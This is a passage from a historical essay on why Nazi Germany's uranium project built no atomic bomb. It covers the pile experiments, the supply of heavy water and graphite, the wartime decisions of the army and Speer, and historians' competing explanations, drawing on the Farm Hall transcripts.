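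The groups also competed for uranium. In the spring of 1940 Harteck proposed a pile moderated by dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide). It would have been useless as a source of power, but the cold would slow the neutrons further and make them more likely to split uranium-235. The chemical company I.G. Farben lent him 15 tons of dry ice. Harteck asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they could spare and received 185 kilograms of oxide, far too little to show any multiplication of neutrons before the ice evaporated. Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tons would have made such a pile self-sustaining. Germany may not have had that much refined oxide then, but nobody repeated Harteck's experiment even after Diebner used 25 tons in a single experiment two years later.

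### Bothe's graphite

In January 1941 Walther Bothe, an experimental physicist in Heidelberg, tested whether graphite could serve as a moderator. He placed a neutron source in a graphite sphere just over a metre wide and measured the diffusion length, which indicates how far a slow neutron travels through a material before a nucleus absorbs it. Bothe found about 35 centimetres, but the correct value is about 50. Absorption is inversely proportional to the square of the diffusion length, so his graphite seemed to absorb about twice as many neutrons as it should have. He concluded that graphite would not work.

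In the usual account, which Reed follows, this was an experimental error that deprived Germany of its best moderator. The graphite probably contained traces of boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons very strongly. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham 1998) reports that impurities had misled Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris in the same way.

Walker regards the story of a fatal error as a post-war myth. Hanle, who had helped to start the project, doubted Bothe's result, made his own measurements, and showed that Bothe had not allowed enough for impurities. He sent his findings directly to Army Ordnance. Officials there thought Hanle was probably right and that very pure graphite would probably work, but they judged the purification far too expensive, and heavy water from occupied Norway seemed much cheaper.

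Both accounts accept that Bothe's sample was impure, but they differ over whether the army knew this. Walker has the better evidence, because he relies on Army Ordnance's own review of February 1942. Ord's statement that nobody corrected the Germans is therefore not quite right. It is less certain that the army was right about the cost. Popp and de Klerk quote the same review as calling purer carbon practically impossible to make. In correspondence with Heisenberg in 1947, however, Siemens indicated that it could have produced purer graphite without difficulty, and that no customer had needed it.

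Contrary to the usual verdict, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Bothe measured correctly, and that heavy water was the right choice because German graphite, made from coal, was less pure than American graphite, made from oil. Reed is an author of both verdicts. However, the new study dates the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before the measurement that supposedly decided it. If that date is right, Bothe only confirmed a decision the army had already made. The Americans kept their own graphite results secret. To deal with impurities, Fermi's group measured the absorption of 13 types of graphite.

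### Heavy water from Norway

Heavy water makes up about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water. When an electric current splits water, the light hydrogen escapes more readily, so the remaining water slowly becomes richer in heavy water. The process uses so much electricity that before the war only Norsk Hydro produced heavy water on a large scale. The company used hydroelectric power to make hydrogen for fertiliser at Vemork, near the town of Rjukan, and obtained heavy water as a by-product. In March 1940, weeks before the German invasion, a French intelligence officer secured the whole stock of 185 kilograms. Waltham recounts that the officer booked himself on two flights as a precaution. The Germans forced down the plane to Amsterdam and searched it, while the officer landed in Scotland with the heavy water in 26 cans.

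The Germans captured the plant but not the stock, and at first the plant produced only 10 kilograms a month. At that rate Heisenberg's five tons would have taken nearly 42 years. Harteck developed a better process that eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month, a rate that would have produced five tons in a little over two years.

Norsk Hydro did not supply enough heavy water, partly because it gave priority to fertiliser and partly because the Allies attacked. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the heavy-water cells in February 1943. American bombers struck the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. German planners gave up expanding production in Norway for fear of more sabotage, and they never built a large plant in Germany. The biggest German piles had only about a ton and a half of heavy water. The attacks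 delayed the project, but the German authorities had decided before the first successful raid to keep it small.

### From layers to cubes

Neutrons have to leave the uranium quickly to slow down in the moderator. In a wide plate, a neutron moving sideways travels a long way through the metal, whereas a small lump has moderator on every side. Heisenberg still preferred plates because their behaviour was easier to calculate. Diebner began to break the uranium into lumps in the first half of 1942, and Fermi was doing the same in Chicago.

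The main experiments, with figures mostly from Reed, were these:

| Pile | Place and date | Uranium | Moderator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-I, B-II | Berlin, from December 1940 | Up to 6.8 tons of oxide, in layers | Paraffin | Net loss of neutrons |
| L-III | Leipzig, autumn 1941 | 140 kg of oxide, in layers | 160 kg of heavy water | No measurable gain |
| L-IV | Leipzig, May to June 1942 | 570 to 750 kg of metal powder, in layers | 140 kg of heavy water | Gain of about 1% |
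| G-I | Gottow, summer 1942 | 25 tons of oxide in 6,802 cells | 4 tons of paraffin | No gain |
| G-II | Gottow, April 1943 | 108 metal cubes, 230 kg | Frozen heavy water | Better than any earlier pile |
| G-III | Gottow, late 1943 | 240 metal cubes, 560 kg | 590 kg of heavy water | Gain of 6% |
| B-VI | Berlin, spring 1944 | 0.9 to 2.1 tons of metal plates | 1.5 tons of heavy water | Gain, but disputed how large |
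| B-VII | Berlin, late 1944 | 1.25 tons of metal plates | 1.5 tons of heavy water, with graphite around it | Higher gain, not self-sustaining |
| B-VIII | Haigerloch, spring 1945 | 664 metal cubes, about 1.5 tons | 1.5 tons of heavy water, with graphite around it | Not self-sustaining |

The Leipzig pile L-IV was the first in Germany to give out more neutrons than its source supplied. Döpel packed uranium powder and heavy water into an aluminium sphere about 80 centimetres across and lowered it into a tank of water. The gain was only about 1%, but it showed that fission was outpacing absorption, and Heisenberg and Döpel wrote that simply enlarging the arrangement would produce a working pile. They estimated that it would take about five tons of heavy water and ten tons of solid uranium metal. (Sources disagree about how much uranium L-IV itself contained. Heisenberg said 600 kilograms at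 the time, which favours the lower figure in the table.)

On 23 June 1942 hydrogen released from the water exploded and destroyed the sphere, along with its uranium and heavy water. Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped, and the Leipzig experiments ended. Uranium powder had caught fire and burned an earlier Leipzig pile in December 1941, and Döpel recommended that all later piles use solid metal.

Diebner's young team at Gottow worked with whatever materials it could find. For the G-I experiment, the team spooned uranium oxide powder into thousands of cells in blocks of paraffin. For G-II it froze cubes of uranium metal into heavy ice, and for G-III it hung the cubes on thin wires in liquid heavy water. Karl-Heinz Höcker, the theorist who evaluated the results for the project, found the lattice of cubes clearly better than layers and thought cylinders would be better still. Meanwhile, Heisenberg's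 Berlin group waited for large cast uranium plates that the manufacturer found hard to make.

A well-equipped bunker for the Berlin piles was ready by the spring of 1944, and Heisenberg built piles there from uranium plates. He told Albert Vögler, the industrialist and president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, that B-VI had multiplied neutrons more than any earlier experiment, but that another arrangement of the metal could do better. Walker judges that B-VI's results fell short of those at Gottow. B-VII did better than B-VI because it had a jacket of ten tons of graphite, which reflected escaping neutrons back inside. According to Reed, even this improvement did not lead anyone to question Bothe's measurement.

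A shortage of refined uranium held back all these groups, although Germany had plenty of ore and raw oxide. After invading Belgium, Germany shipped home 370 tons of uranium oxide belonging to the mining company Union Minière. Popp and de Klerk write that the project used none of it, but Reed describes a 1940 experiment in Berlin with two tons of a uranium compound seized from the same firm. Popp and de Klerk calculate that the project received only about five tons of metal during the whole war. Popp and colleagues cite a higher estimate from an older history, which puts national production at 13.7 tons, still less than one fuel load for the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge.

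### The last pile at Haigerloch

By January 1945 the Soviet army was approaching Berlin. Walther Gerlach, a Munich physicist who had run the project for a year, ordered the group to leave with its materials. They went first to Diebner's new laboratory at Stadtilm in central Germany. Heisenberg then pressed Gerlach to send them on to Haigerloch, a village in the south-west where workers had enlarged a wine cellar in a cliff. Most of a month passed before rebuilding began. Heisenberg and Wirtz had accepted Höcker's advice and planned to use cylinders, but they had no time to make them, so they used Diebner's cubes.

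B-VIII consisted of 664 uranium cubes, each 5 centimetres wide, on 78 wires. The physicists hung them in an empty tank, put a neutron source in the middle, and pumped in heavy water while watching the neutron count. Their only safeguard against a runaway reaction was a lump of cadmium to throw into the tank. The count rose but levelled off when the tank was full. The group estimated that the pile would have to be half as large again to sustain a chain reaction.

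The reproduction factor, k, expresses how close a pile is to sustaining itself. It is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. When k is below 1, each neutron from the source leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, and the reaction dies out once the source is removed. At k = 1 it continues unaided. Reed reports that in 2009 a group of Italian nuclear engineers modelled B-VIII with software for designing modern reactors. They had to guess at the purity of some materials, so they tried three sets of assumptions, and every time k came out at about 0.85. By the formula, the pile would have multiplied the source's neutrons nearly seven times and still been some way from a chain reaction.

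The model also suggests that widening the gaps between the cubes would have worked better than adding more material in the same pattern. A neutron needs to cross about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down fully, but the gaps were only 5 to 8 centimetres. Wider gaps would have required more heavy water for the same uranium, and the group had none to spare. The first American heavy-water pile, which ran from May 1944, used over six tons of heavy water. Fermi's first pile, which contained more than 40 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, is a less useful comparison because it used graphite, and graphite piles have to be much larger. Alsos troops captured Haigerloch on 23 April 1945.

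### Enrichment and element 94

German scientists studied six ways of separating isotopes, all on a laboratory scale. Harteck and Groth began with thermal diffusion, which Frisch and Peierls had also favoured. It hardly worked on uranium hexafluoride, the only practical gas that contains uranium. Harteck and Groth abandoned the method after about a year and a half, in the spring of 1941 according to Walker and in the autumn according to Popp and colleagues.

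Harteck and Groth then turned to centrifuges and had the Anschütz company build one based on an American machine by the physicist Jesse Beams. Shortages and bombing slowed the work, and the German machines never got past the experimental stage. Beams examined the results after the war and concluded that the Germans in 1945 were still far behind where the Americans had been when they stopped their own centrifuge research at the end of 1943.

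The alternative was plutonium, which the Germans knew only as element 94. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, reported that a running pile would produce a new element suitable as an explosive. An American article, published before such research became secret, helped the Germans identify the right element. Von Weizsäcker drafted a patent application that described collecting enough element 94 in one place, for instance in a bomb. When Wirtz applied for a patent on a pile in August 1941, he did not mention explosives.

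Almost no experiments on element 94 followed. Without a working pile, a cyclotron was the only practical way to make a measurable sample. Nine of the 14 cyclotrons operating in 1939 were in the United States, and Germany had only a very small accelerator at Bonn. Bothe's cyclotron in Heidelberg was not running until the autumn of 1944. There was another in occupied Copenhagen, and a third was being completed in Paris, but the project used neither to make element 94. Kurt Starke, a chemist in Berlin, produced traces of element 93, which decays into element 94. The technical chapters of Army Ordnance's review of the project in early 1942 drew on about 140 secret reports, none of them about element 94.

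Contrary to this record, Walker wrote in 2005, following the historian Rainer Karlsch, that some of Diebner's scientists built and tested a small nuclear device in the last months of the war, using shaped explosive charges, a little enriched uranium and a compound of heavy hydrogen. He allowed that it may not have produced any nuclear reactions. Popp and colleagues say the weapons Karlsch describes were impossible. Germany also never enriched a useful quantity of uranium, which counts against the claim.

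### The review of 1941 and the meeting with Speer

Until the autumn of 1941 nobody in authority had asked when the research would produce useful results. Germany appeared to be winning, and Walker argues in his later book that powerful new weapons seemed unnecessary. That changed when the advance on Moscow stalled. On 27 November Heisenberg sent in a progress report, in which he did not mention explosives. He had no doubt that a self-sustaining pile was possible, and said it would require five to ten tons of heavy water, the same weight of cast uranium metal, and some preliminary tests. The main experiment would take about two months once the metal arrived, but he gave no date for its arrival. He also warned that Germany could not expect to produce heavy water on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers.

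On 5 December Schumann wrote to the directors of the institutes involved that, because of the strain on the war economy, the work could continue only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". According to Popp and de Klerk, "the foreseeable future" meant within about nine months. The directors met on 16 December, and the army decided to cut its funding sharply and return the project to the Reich Research Council.

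Diebner and his colleagues summed up the research in a long report in February 1942. They proposed building an experimental pile first, followed by a practical machine, military uses for it such as driving ships and submarines, and a uranium explosive. They estimated that a bomb would need roughly 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, close to the range the American academy had given three months earlier. Army Ordnance concluded that neither side could win the war with such weapons.

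The scientists then had to find new patrons, because without an important project they could lose their exemption from military service. The army had already called up Harteck and von Weizsäcker, and Heisenberg and others had to use their connections to get the orders reversed. In a lecture to leading officials on 26 February, Heisenberg said that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable power but was very hard to obtain, and that a running pile could produce another explosive. He also pointed to American work, as von Weizsäcker had in September 1941 when he sent the armed forces a Swedish newspaper's report of an Allied bomb project. The Germans did not speed up their research in response, but Walker concludes that they continued it partly because the Americans seemed to be working on the problem.

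By June 1942 some officers had become interested in a bomb, and Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, called the scientists to a meeting. Walker's archival references date the surviving text of Heisenberg's talk to 4 June, which is better evidence than Reed's date of 6 June for the meeting. The audience included General Emil Leeb, head of Army Ordnance, and Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was responsible for aircraft production.

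Heisenberg reported the success at Leipzig and said that a sphere three to six times as wide should sustain a chain reaction. He said that an explosive millions of times more powerful than any existing one might be possible "one day", using element 94. Progress, he said, was limited mainly by the supply of materials, above all heavy water. In Reed's blunter account, Heisenberg advised that Germany could not produce a bomb because it could not enrich uranium on a large scale. Yet Heisenberg ended the written version of his talk by warning that if the war with America lasted several more years, atomic energy might suddenly decide it.

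Speer came away convinced that there would be no bomb during the war. He approved some construction, including the Berlin bunker for a large pile. He also offered to build cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones, but Heisenberg declined, saying that German physicists lacked the experience. Popp and de Klerk find this answer absurd, since a member of Bothe's group had trained on the cyclotron at Berkeley. They also note that the project's secret reports contain no requests for more money, staff or equipment. Milch later recalled the scientists' presentation as unconvincing. The Leipzig pile exploded nineteen days after the date on Heisenberg's talk.

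The project stayed divided after the change of management. Heisenberg replaced Diebner at the Berlin institute, and Diebner returned to Gottow, where the army kept paying for his experiments until March 1943. Esau regained formal control of the research, but Speer's circle soon wanted him out. Gerlach took over on 1 January 1944 and kept supporting both Heisenberg's and Diebner's groups. In April 1944 Vögler asked Heisenberg whether the experiments had brought "energy bombs" any closer, but no reply survives.

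### Money, people and the opposite decision in America

The German uranium project cost about 10 million marks from 1939 to 1945. Popp and de Klerk convert this to $2 million, but the 1940 exchange rate that Popp and colleagues use gives $4 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, 500 to 1,000 times as much, and the electricity for one of its separation plants cost nearly $8 million. Germany spent about 200 times as much on the V-2 rocket as on uranium.

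Fewer than a hundred people worked on the project, almost all of them existing university and institute staff. About three-quarters of their work was basic science, such as measuring the properties of nuclei, which left at most about a quarter for the piles and separation experiments. In 1941 the army drafted ten of the Berlin institute's younger employees, including most of the doctoral students working on uranium.

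The decisions that kept the project at this size coincided almost week by week with American decisions to expand:

| Date | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 1941 | Heisenberg lists the materials a pile needs and gives no date for a finished one | Bush sends Roosevelt the academy's report, which expects bombs in three or four years |
| 5 to 6 December 1941 | Schumann demands results in the foreseeable future | Conant announces an all-out effort; Arthur Compton takes charge of piles |
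| 16 to 20 December 1941 | The army decides to cut its funding and hand over the project | Compton proposes a schedule for making plutonium |
| February to March 1942 | Diebner's group puts an experimental pile first and an explosive later | Roosevelt writes that time is "very much of the essence" |
| June 1942 | Speer approves a bunker for a pile | The army's engineers take over the financing |

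Compton's schedule called for a chain reaction by October 1942, a pilot plant for plutonium by October 1943, and usable quantities of plutonium by the end of 1944. The Americans reached each goal within about two months of its deadline, according to the dates Reed gives.

In mid-1942 the German and American experiments were still at a similar stage. Döpel's Leipzig pile showed a small neutron gain in about May, and Fermi's group obtained its first comparable result in June or July. Fermi's pile was already much larger, with some 32 tons of graphite, while the Leipzig pile held 140 kilograms of heavy water. The two governments differed more in how long they would wait for results. The German army wanted them within about nine months, whereas Roosevelt went ahead even though his advisers had told him to expect nothing for at least three years.

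## Why Germany built no bomb: the competing explanations

The German army gave up the uranium project because it did not expect anything useful from it in time. Historians and physicists have argued since 1945 about why the project had so little to offer after two years of work. Their arguments often merge three claims: that Germany tried to build an atomic bomb and failed, that it never tried, and that its scientists could have tried but chose not to for reasons of conscience.

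Part of the dispute is over what counts as trying to build a bomb. Evidence can show how hard the scientists worked and on what, but not whether that work amounted to an attempt. Walker writes that whether the Germans tried "depends on the meaning of 'try'". If trying means the huge industrial effort a bomb would obviously need, the Nazi state did not try. If it means getting as far as possible with the materials at hand, the scientists did. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but deny that the scientists worked as hard as they could. Landsman's long review of the literature, *Getting even with Heisenberg* (2002), calls the German work a feasibility study and counts such a study as part of an attempt.

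### The story of a moral refusal

The claim that German physicists withheld a bomb from Hitler goes back to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held ten of them after the war. On the evening of the Hiroshima bombing, von Weizsäcker told the others that they had not really wanted to make a bomb, and could have succeeded if they had been as devoted to the work as the Americans. Hahn replied that he did not believe it and was very happy they had not succeeded.

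In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk published the strongest version of the story in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*. He had interviewed Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker, and he portrayed Heisenberg as secretly preventing a bomb he could have built. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts*, says Jungk embellished the interviews. Heisenberg wrote to Jungk that he did not want readers to think he had resisted Hitler, but Jungk printed only the complimentary part of the letter. According to Landsman, Jungk later abandoned the heroic portrait.

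Heisenberg's own explanations do not describe a refusal to build a bomb. In 1947 he wrote that the experts never pressed for a great industrial effort because they would have had to promise early results, which they knew they could not deliver. At Farm Hall he had said privately that they would not have had "the moral courage" to recommend in the spring of 1942 that the government put 120,000 men on the task. Later he said he was glad that events had spared him a moral decision. Gottstein, who worked at Heisenberg's institute for 20 years and writes in his defence, concludes that the outcome had nothing to do with moral scruples, sabotage or incompetence.

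What the scientists told their government is strong evidence against the claim that they refused to build a bomb. Anyone determined to keep a bomb from Hitler would have concealed the plutonium route. Heisenberg described it to military audiences at least twice in 1942, including in his lecture of 26 February, which Physics Today (1995) printed in translation. Yet after the war he told one historian that the scientists had kept it to themselves. Von Weizsäcker's story also changed. Long after the war, he told a family biographer that he had hoped the new weapon would give him political influence and a way to make Hitler end the war.

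Popp and de Klerk defend a milder version, in which the scientists avoided learning too much so that nobody would order them to build a bomb, but did not sabotage anything. They quote Heisenberg, who later said his circle feared someone would say, "Now let's go for the atomic bomb". Heisenberg also admitted that he had opposed Harteck's plan for a large experiment with some 20 tons of uranium oxide, and he stopped a plan to move the Copenhagen cyclotron to Berlin. In Paris, the German physicist Wolfgang Gentner agreed with Joliot to keep the cyclotron there out of military work, and a technician made sure it was broken whenever a member of the uranium project wanted to use it. Esau warned his colleagues that too much talk of a bomb could put them behind barbed wire for two years, and that they would be lost if they then had no bomb to show.

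Popp and de Klerk argue that so many delays cannot be a coincidence. They think Army Ordnance also wanted to avoid a bomb programme, because it would have taken resources from more urgent weapons projects.

The obstruction in Paris is good evidence about Gentner, but most of the other evidence comes from interviews given after the war by men who had every reason to say they had held back. The argument from coincidence works only if the delays had no ordinary causes, and several did. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk listed the choice of heavy water over graphite among the project's unexplained oddities, but in their 2026 paper with Reed they call it correct. The newer paper says only "We will never know" about the scientists' motives.

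### Copenhagen, September 1941

Supporters of the moral explanation rely on Heisenberg's conversation with Niels Bohr in occupied Denmark. Heisenberg travelled to Copenhagen for a conference at the German Culture Institute, a propaganda body that Bohr boycotted. In Gottstein's account, which comes partly from Heisenberg, the conference was the only way to get a visa. Heisenberg wanted to ask whether the world's few nuclear physicists might agree not to build atomic bombs. He approached the subject indirectly, on a walk, because he could have been executed for discussing secret work. Bohr broke off the conversation as soon as he understood that Heisenberg thought such bombs were possible.

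Bohr remembered it differently. After reading Jungk's book, he drafted several letters to Heisenberg but never sent them, and the Niels Bohr Archive released the drafts in 2002. In one, according to Landsman's summary, Bohr recalled that Heisenberg had been confident of a German victory and had made it clear that he was leading a programme to develop atomic weapons. Von Weizsäcker answered that Bohr was deeply mistaken and that the Germans had already stopped working on a bomb by then. That claim is hard to reconcile with his alerting the German armed forces that same month to a press report of an Allied bomb project.

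Gottstein replies that Bohr wrote the drafts at least 16 years after the event. He also cites a letter Heisenberg wrote to his wife before leaving Copenhagen. It describes a pleasant evening at Bohr's home two days after the failed conversation. Heisenberg played the piano and Bohr read aloud. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought that the two men had simply misunderstood each other.

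The two versions agree that Heisenberg expected Germany to win, said he knew that atomic weapons were possible, and never got to finish. They differ over what he meant to ask. Even if Gottstein is right about the question, asking it was not a refusal to build a bomb. Heisenberg had already concluded that Germany could not make one for years, and in a letter of October 1941 he called the idea of large-scale atomic destruction imagination run wild. His wife later wrote that he was tormented by the thought of American bombs falling on Germany in a long war. An agreement among physicists would have required no sacrifice from Germany and might have protected the country, so it would have suited a German patriot as well as an opponent of the weapon.

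### What the Farm Hall recordings contain

The Farm Hall recordings are the best evidence of what the German scientists understood. The British held ten of them at Farm Hall from July 1945 to early January 1946 and hid microphones in the rooms. Europhysics News (2007) lists the ten as Heisenberg, Hahn, von Weizsäcker, Harteck, Gerlach, Wirtz, the younger scientists Diebner, Bagge and Korsching, and Max von Laue, who had played little or no part in the German project. Staff recorded the conversations on coated discs, translated what seemed relevant, and sent the translations to a few senior British and American officials. The full transcripts stayed secret until the early 1990s.

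Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes the limits of this evidence. The listeners transcribed only what they thought important, mainly technical talk about bombs. The staff reused the recording discs, so the German wording is lost apart from a few passages, as is the prisoners' tone of voice.

At six o'clock on 6 August 1945 the prisoners heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Heisenberg did not believe it was a nuclear weapon, because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. In the extracts printed by Physics Today, Hahn asked whether 30 kilograms would be enough, and Heisenberg said it would not go off. Hahn then asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms were needed. Heisenberg answered that it might be 50, 500 or 5,000 and that "we don't know the order of magnitude".

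The large figure came from a model called a random walk. Heisenberg assumed that a neutron moves about 6 centimetres between collisions, each time in a random direction, and that an explosion takes about 80 generations of fission. After 80 random steps a neutron has typically drifted

6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres

from its starting point, so he took 54 centimetres as the radius of the bomb. A uranium ball of that size would in fact weigh more than 12 tons, so even his conversion to two tons was careless. The larger mistake was to suppose that the ball had to contain a neutron's descendants for all 80 generations. A bomb can lose many neutrons through its surface as long as enough remain to make each generation larger than the one before.

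A nine o'clock broadcast removed any doubt that the bomb was nuclear. On 14 August Heisenberg lectured the others on an essentially correct theory of the bomb, with a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that radius has a mass of about 19 kilograms, which is reasonable for a core inside a heavy tamper.

The wartime evidence mostly points to kilograms:

| Date | Amount for a bomb | Evidence |
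|---|---|---|
| February 1942 | 10 to 100 kg | Army Ordnance's report, which does not explain the estimate |
| June 1942 | "About the size of a pineapple" | Heisenberg's reported answer to Field Marshal Milch |
| About 1942 | A few kilograms | Memoirs of Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin |
| During the war | 50 kg | Hahn's recollection at Farm Hall |
| 6 August 1945 | Two tons | Heisenberg at Farm Hall |
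| 14 August 1945 | About 19 kg, from a radius of 6.2 cm | Heisenberg's lecture |

Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, looked for the missing calculation in Heisenberg's reports of 1939 and 1940. They found a formula for a uranium ball with a tamper around it and a neutron source inside:

n′/n = 1 / cos(R/l)

Here n is the number of neutrons the source supplies each second, n′ is the number that escape, R is the radius of the ball, and l is a length that depends on how neutrons spread and multiply in the material. When R reaches πl/2, the critical radius, the cosine falls to zero and the ratio n′/n becomes infinite, which means that the reaction no longer needs a source. At half that radius, 1.4 neutrons escape for every one supplied. Heisenberg had this formula for a pile and could have adapted it to a bomb to make an estimate as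 rough as that of Frisch and Peierls, but he never did.

Meyer and Schwarz suggest that on 6 August Heisenberg deliberately gave Hahn an old, high figure for the critical mass, to protect his knowledge as a bargaining chip with the Allies. Gottstein thinks it more likely that Heisenberg had never calculated the value and had forgotten his rough estimate. Gottstein's explanation is simpler and fits the transcript better, since Heisenberg had no need to admit that he did not know the order of magnitude if he was guarding a secret. It also fits with his correcting the figure within about a week, which shows that he could do the calculation but probably had not done it before. The debate continues, and McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, still considers one of the wartime papers inadequately understood.

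### Whether scientific mistakes stopped the work

Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos mission, argued in *Alsos* (1947) that the German project failed through incompetence and that the Germans had not grasped even the basics of nuclear weapons. He blamed complacency, political interference, the expulsion of Jewish scientists, and a reverence for Heisenberg that kept colleagues from questioning his mistakes. Goudsmit was wrong on at least one important point, the claim that the Germans had missed plutonium. His view of Heisenberg's standing holds up better, since nobody in the project corrected Heisenberg's belief that a pile would regulate itself.

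The historian Paul Lawrence Rose went further in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), claiming that Heisenberg arrived at a critical mass of tons in 1940 and believed in it throughout the war, and that this error was the true reason Germany had no bomb. Meyer and Schwarz reply that Rose misread the 1939 formula, taking n for the neutrons produced inside the uranium when it stands for those supplied by the source. Rose also argues that the army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms referred to plutonium. Landsman thinks this probable, but notes that the critical mass of plutonium is about a third of that of uranium-235, so the estimate still does not fit a belief that the critical mass of uranium-235 was tons.

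Even if Heisenberg privately believed that a bomb needed tons of fissile material, his belief cannot have decided the matter for the German army, which had an estimate close to the American academy's when it withdrew. Without that estimate, an error as large as Heisenberg's could have ended German interest, just as an estimate that was far too low made a bomb look affordable in Britain.

### Expelled scientists and rival groups

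In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed laws that forced Jewish civil servants, including university professors, out of their posts. Todorov recounts in *Werner Heisenberg* that the physicist Max Planck tried to persuade Hitler that Jewish scientists could be good Germans, and had to leave when Hitler flew into a rage. By Popp and de Klerk's count, a quarter of Germany's physics professors lost their posts. Some physicists who were not under threat, such as Erwin Schrödinger, also left.

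Landsman names four conditions that the Manhattan Project met: a determined group of physicists to start it, firm government support, almost unlimited industrial capacity and labour, and an exceptional concentration of talent. Germany met only the first, and only weakly. On the Allied side, Bethe, Wigner and John von Neumann, all émigrés from central Europe, solved problems for which the German team had no comparable specialists. A German project on the same scale would have needed people like them at dozens of points.

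Germany never reached those points, so the shortage of talent cannot explain why it did not try to build a bomb. Heisenberg's lecture of 14 August shows that the physicists who remained could do the basic theory. The expulsions probably mattered more because they helped Britain and the United States. Peierls had been Heisenberg's student, and he and Frisch made their calculation in Birmingham within a few days. Much of the fear that drove the British and American programmes also came from refugees.

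The German groups were rivals. Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall* records Korsching saying that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany, where "Each one said that the other was unimportant." Gerlach shouted at him not to contradict. Wirtz later claimed that the project could have built a self-sustaining pile if it had combined all its uranium and heavy water. This is doubtful, since the first American heavy-water pile used about four times as much heavy water as any German one. Rivalry did slow work on the piles, but a united group with the same budget and aims would still not have been working on a bomb.

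### A decision that a bomb would come too late

Walker's explanation centres on the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942, when the army was demanding quick results and judged that a bomb would be too difficult to make before the war ended. The physicists reported essentially everything they knew and did not deceive the army. Leeb, the general in charge of Army Ordnance, wrote after the war that, given the research resources available, his office had not expected anyone to use an atomic bomb during it.

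The Farm Hall transcripts support this account in one respect. The prisoners were astonished by Hiroshima because they had thought that nobody, including the Americans, could build a bomb during the war. They said so in private, before they had agreed on a story, which makes the transcripts better evidence than their memoirs.

Walker's account is weaker on how much the Germans knew when they made the decision. He grants that Heisenberg had no comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942, but says that nobody in Britain or the United States had one either. Reed (2025) rejects this comparison in the review *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*. The German reports contain nothing similar to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum and the British and American committee reports, which between March 1940 and November 1941 covered critical mass, explosive yield, triggering, premature detonation,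 tampers, radiation effects and practical engineering.

Reed is right about the documents, but he thinks it largely pointless to ask what Heisenberg understood, because Germany could not have built a bomb anyway. That argument applies only to whether Germany could have succeeded. Heisenberg's understanding still mattered to the decision whether to try. The American government committed to a weapon that its advisers had described in some detail, whereas the German army turned down one that nobody had properly described to it.

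### A programme that nobody began

Popp and colleagues base their own explanation on that gap. They say that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. Heisenberg's theory of an explosive took up about half a page of a 42-page report on piles, and treated a bomb as a pile that runs out of control. He correctly said that a bomb needed almost pure uranium-235, but his reason was wrong. He feared that uranium-238 would capture neutrons as they slowed down, which matters in a pile but hardly at all in a bomb. The army's report of February 1942 covers the splitting of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but omits the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is the reaction that drives a uranium bomb.

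Historians disagree about whether the Germans knew of that reaction. Landsman believes they did, and Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he had always known. All agree that the Germans did no experiments on it. The Germans also never considered how to bring the pieces of a bomb together.

Germany built no bomb partly because nobody with authority asked for a proper study of one. Karl Becker, the general who took over the uranium work in 1939, was a trained chemist and a professor, but he killed himself in April 1940 after the high command blamed him for an ammunition shortage. His successor, Leeb, was a career soldier with no interest in research, and Schumann, the army's head of research, used to call the project "atomic nonsense". The plutonium route became known in Germany in the summer of 1940, a few months after Becker's death. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the project,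 outlined a pile for producing plutonium, but still nothing happened. When Milch asked in June 1942 how big a bomb would be, he was told it would be about the size of a fruit, and he did not request a proper study.

This account fits the surviving reports better than the others, but it explains less than it seems to. Frisch and Peierls had no official instructions either, so the absence of orders does not explain why no German physicist spent a few days on the same problem. Popp and colleagues can only speculate that the refugees wanted to be useful to their new country and that the Germans preferred to keep their distance from a brutal regime.

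It is also compatible with Walker's account. The evidence suggests that the army made a sensible judgement about the war economy on very limited technical advice.

### Whether a German bomb was possible

Popp and colleagues also ask what Germany could have achieved if it had tried. They take costs and timetables from the Manhattan Project and use the V-2 rocket to measure what Germany could afford. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, or $0.8 billion at the 1940 rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar. The American economy was then about 2.3 times the size of the German one, so 2 billion marks was roughly as large a burden for Germany as $2 billion was for the United States.

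| Programme | Cost in dollars | Cost in marks, at 2.5 to the dollar | Multiple of the V-2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 rocket | $0.8 billion | 2.0 billion | 1 |
| Hanford, the American plutonium works | $0.39 billion | 1.0 billion | 0.5 |
| Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory | $0.074 billion | 0.2 billion | 0.1 |
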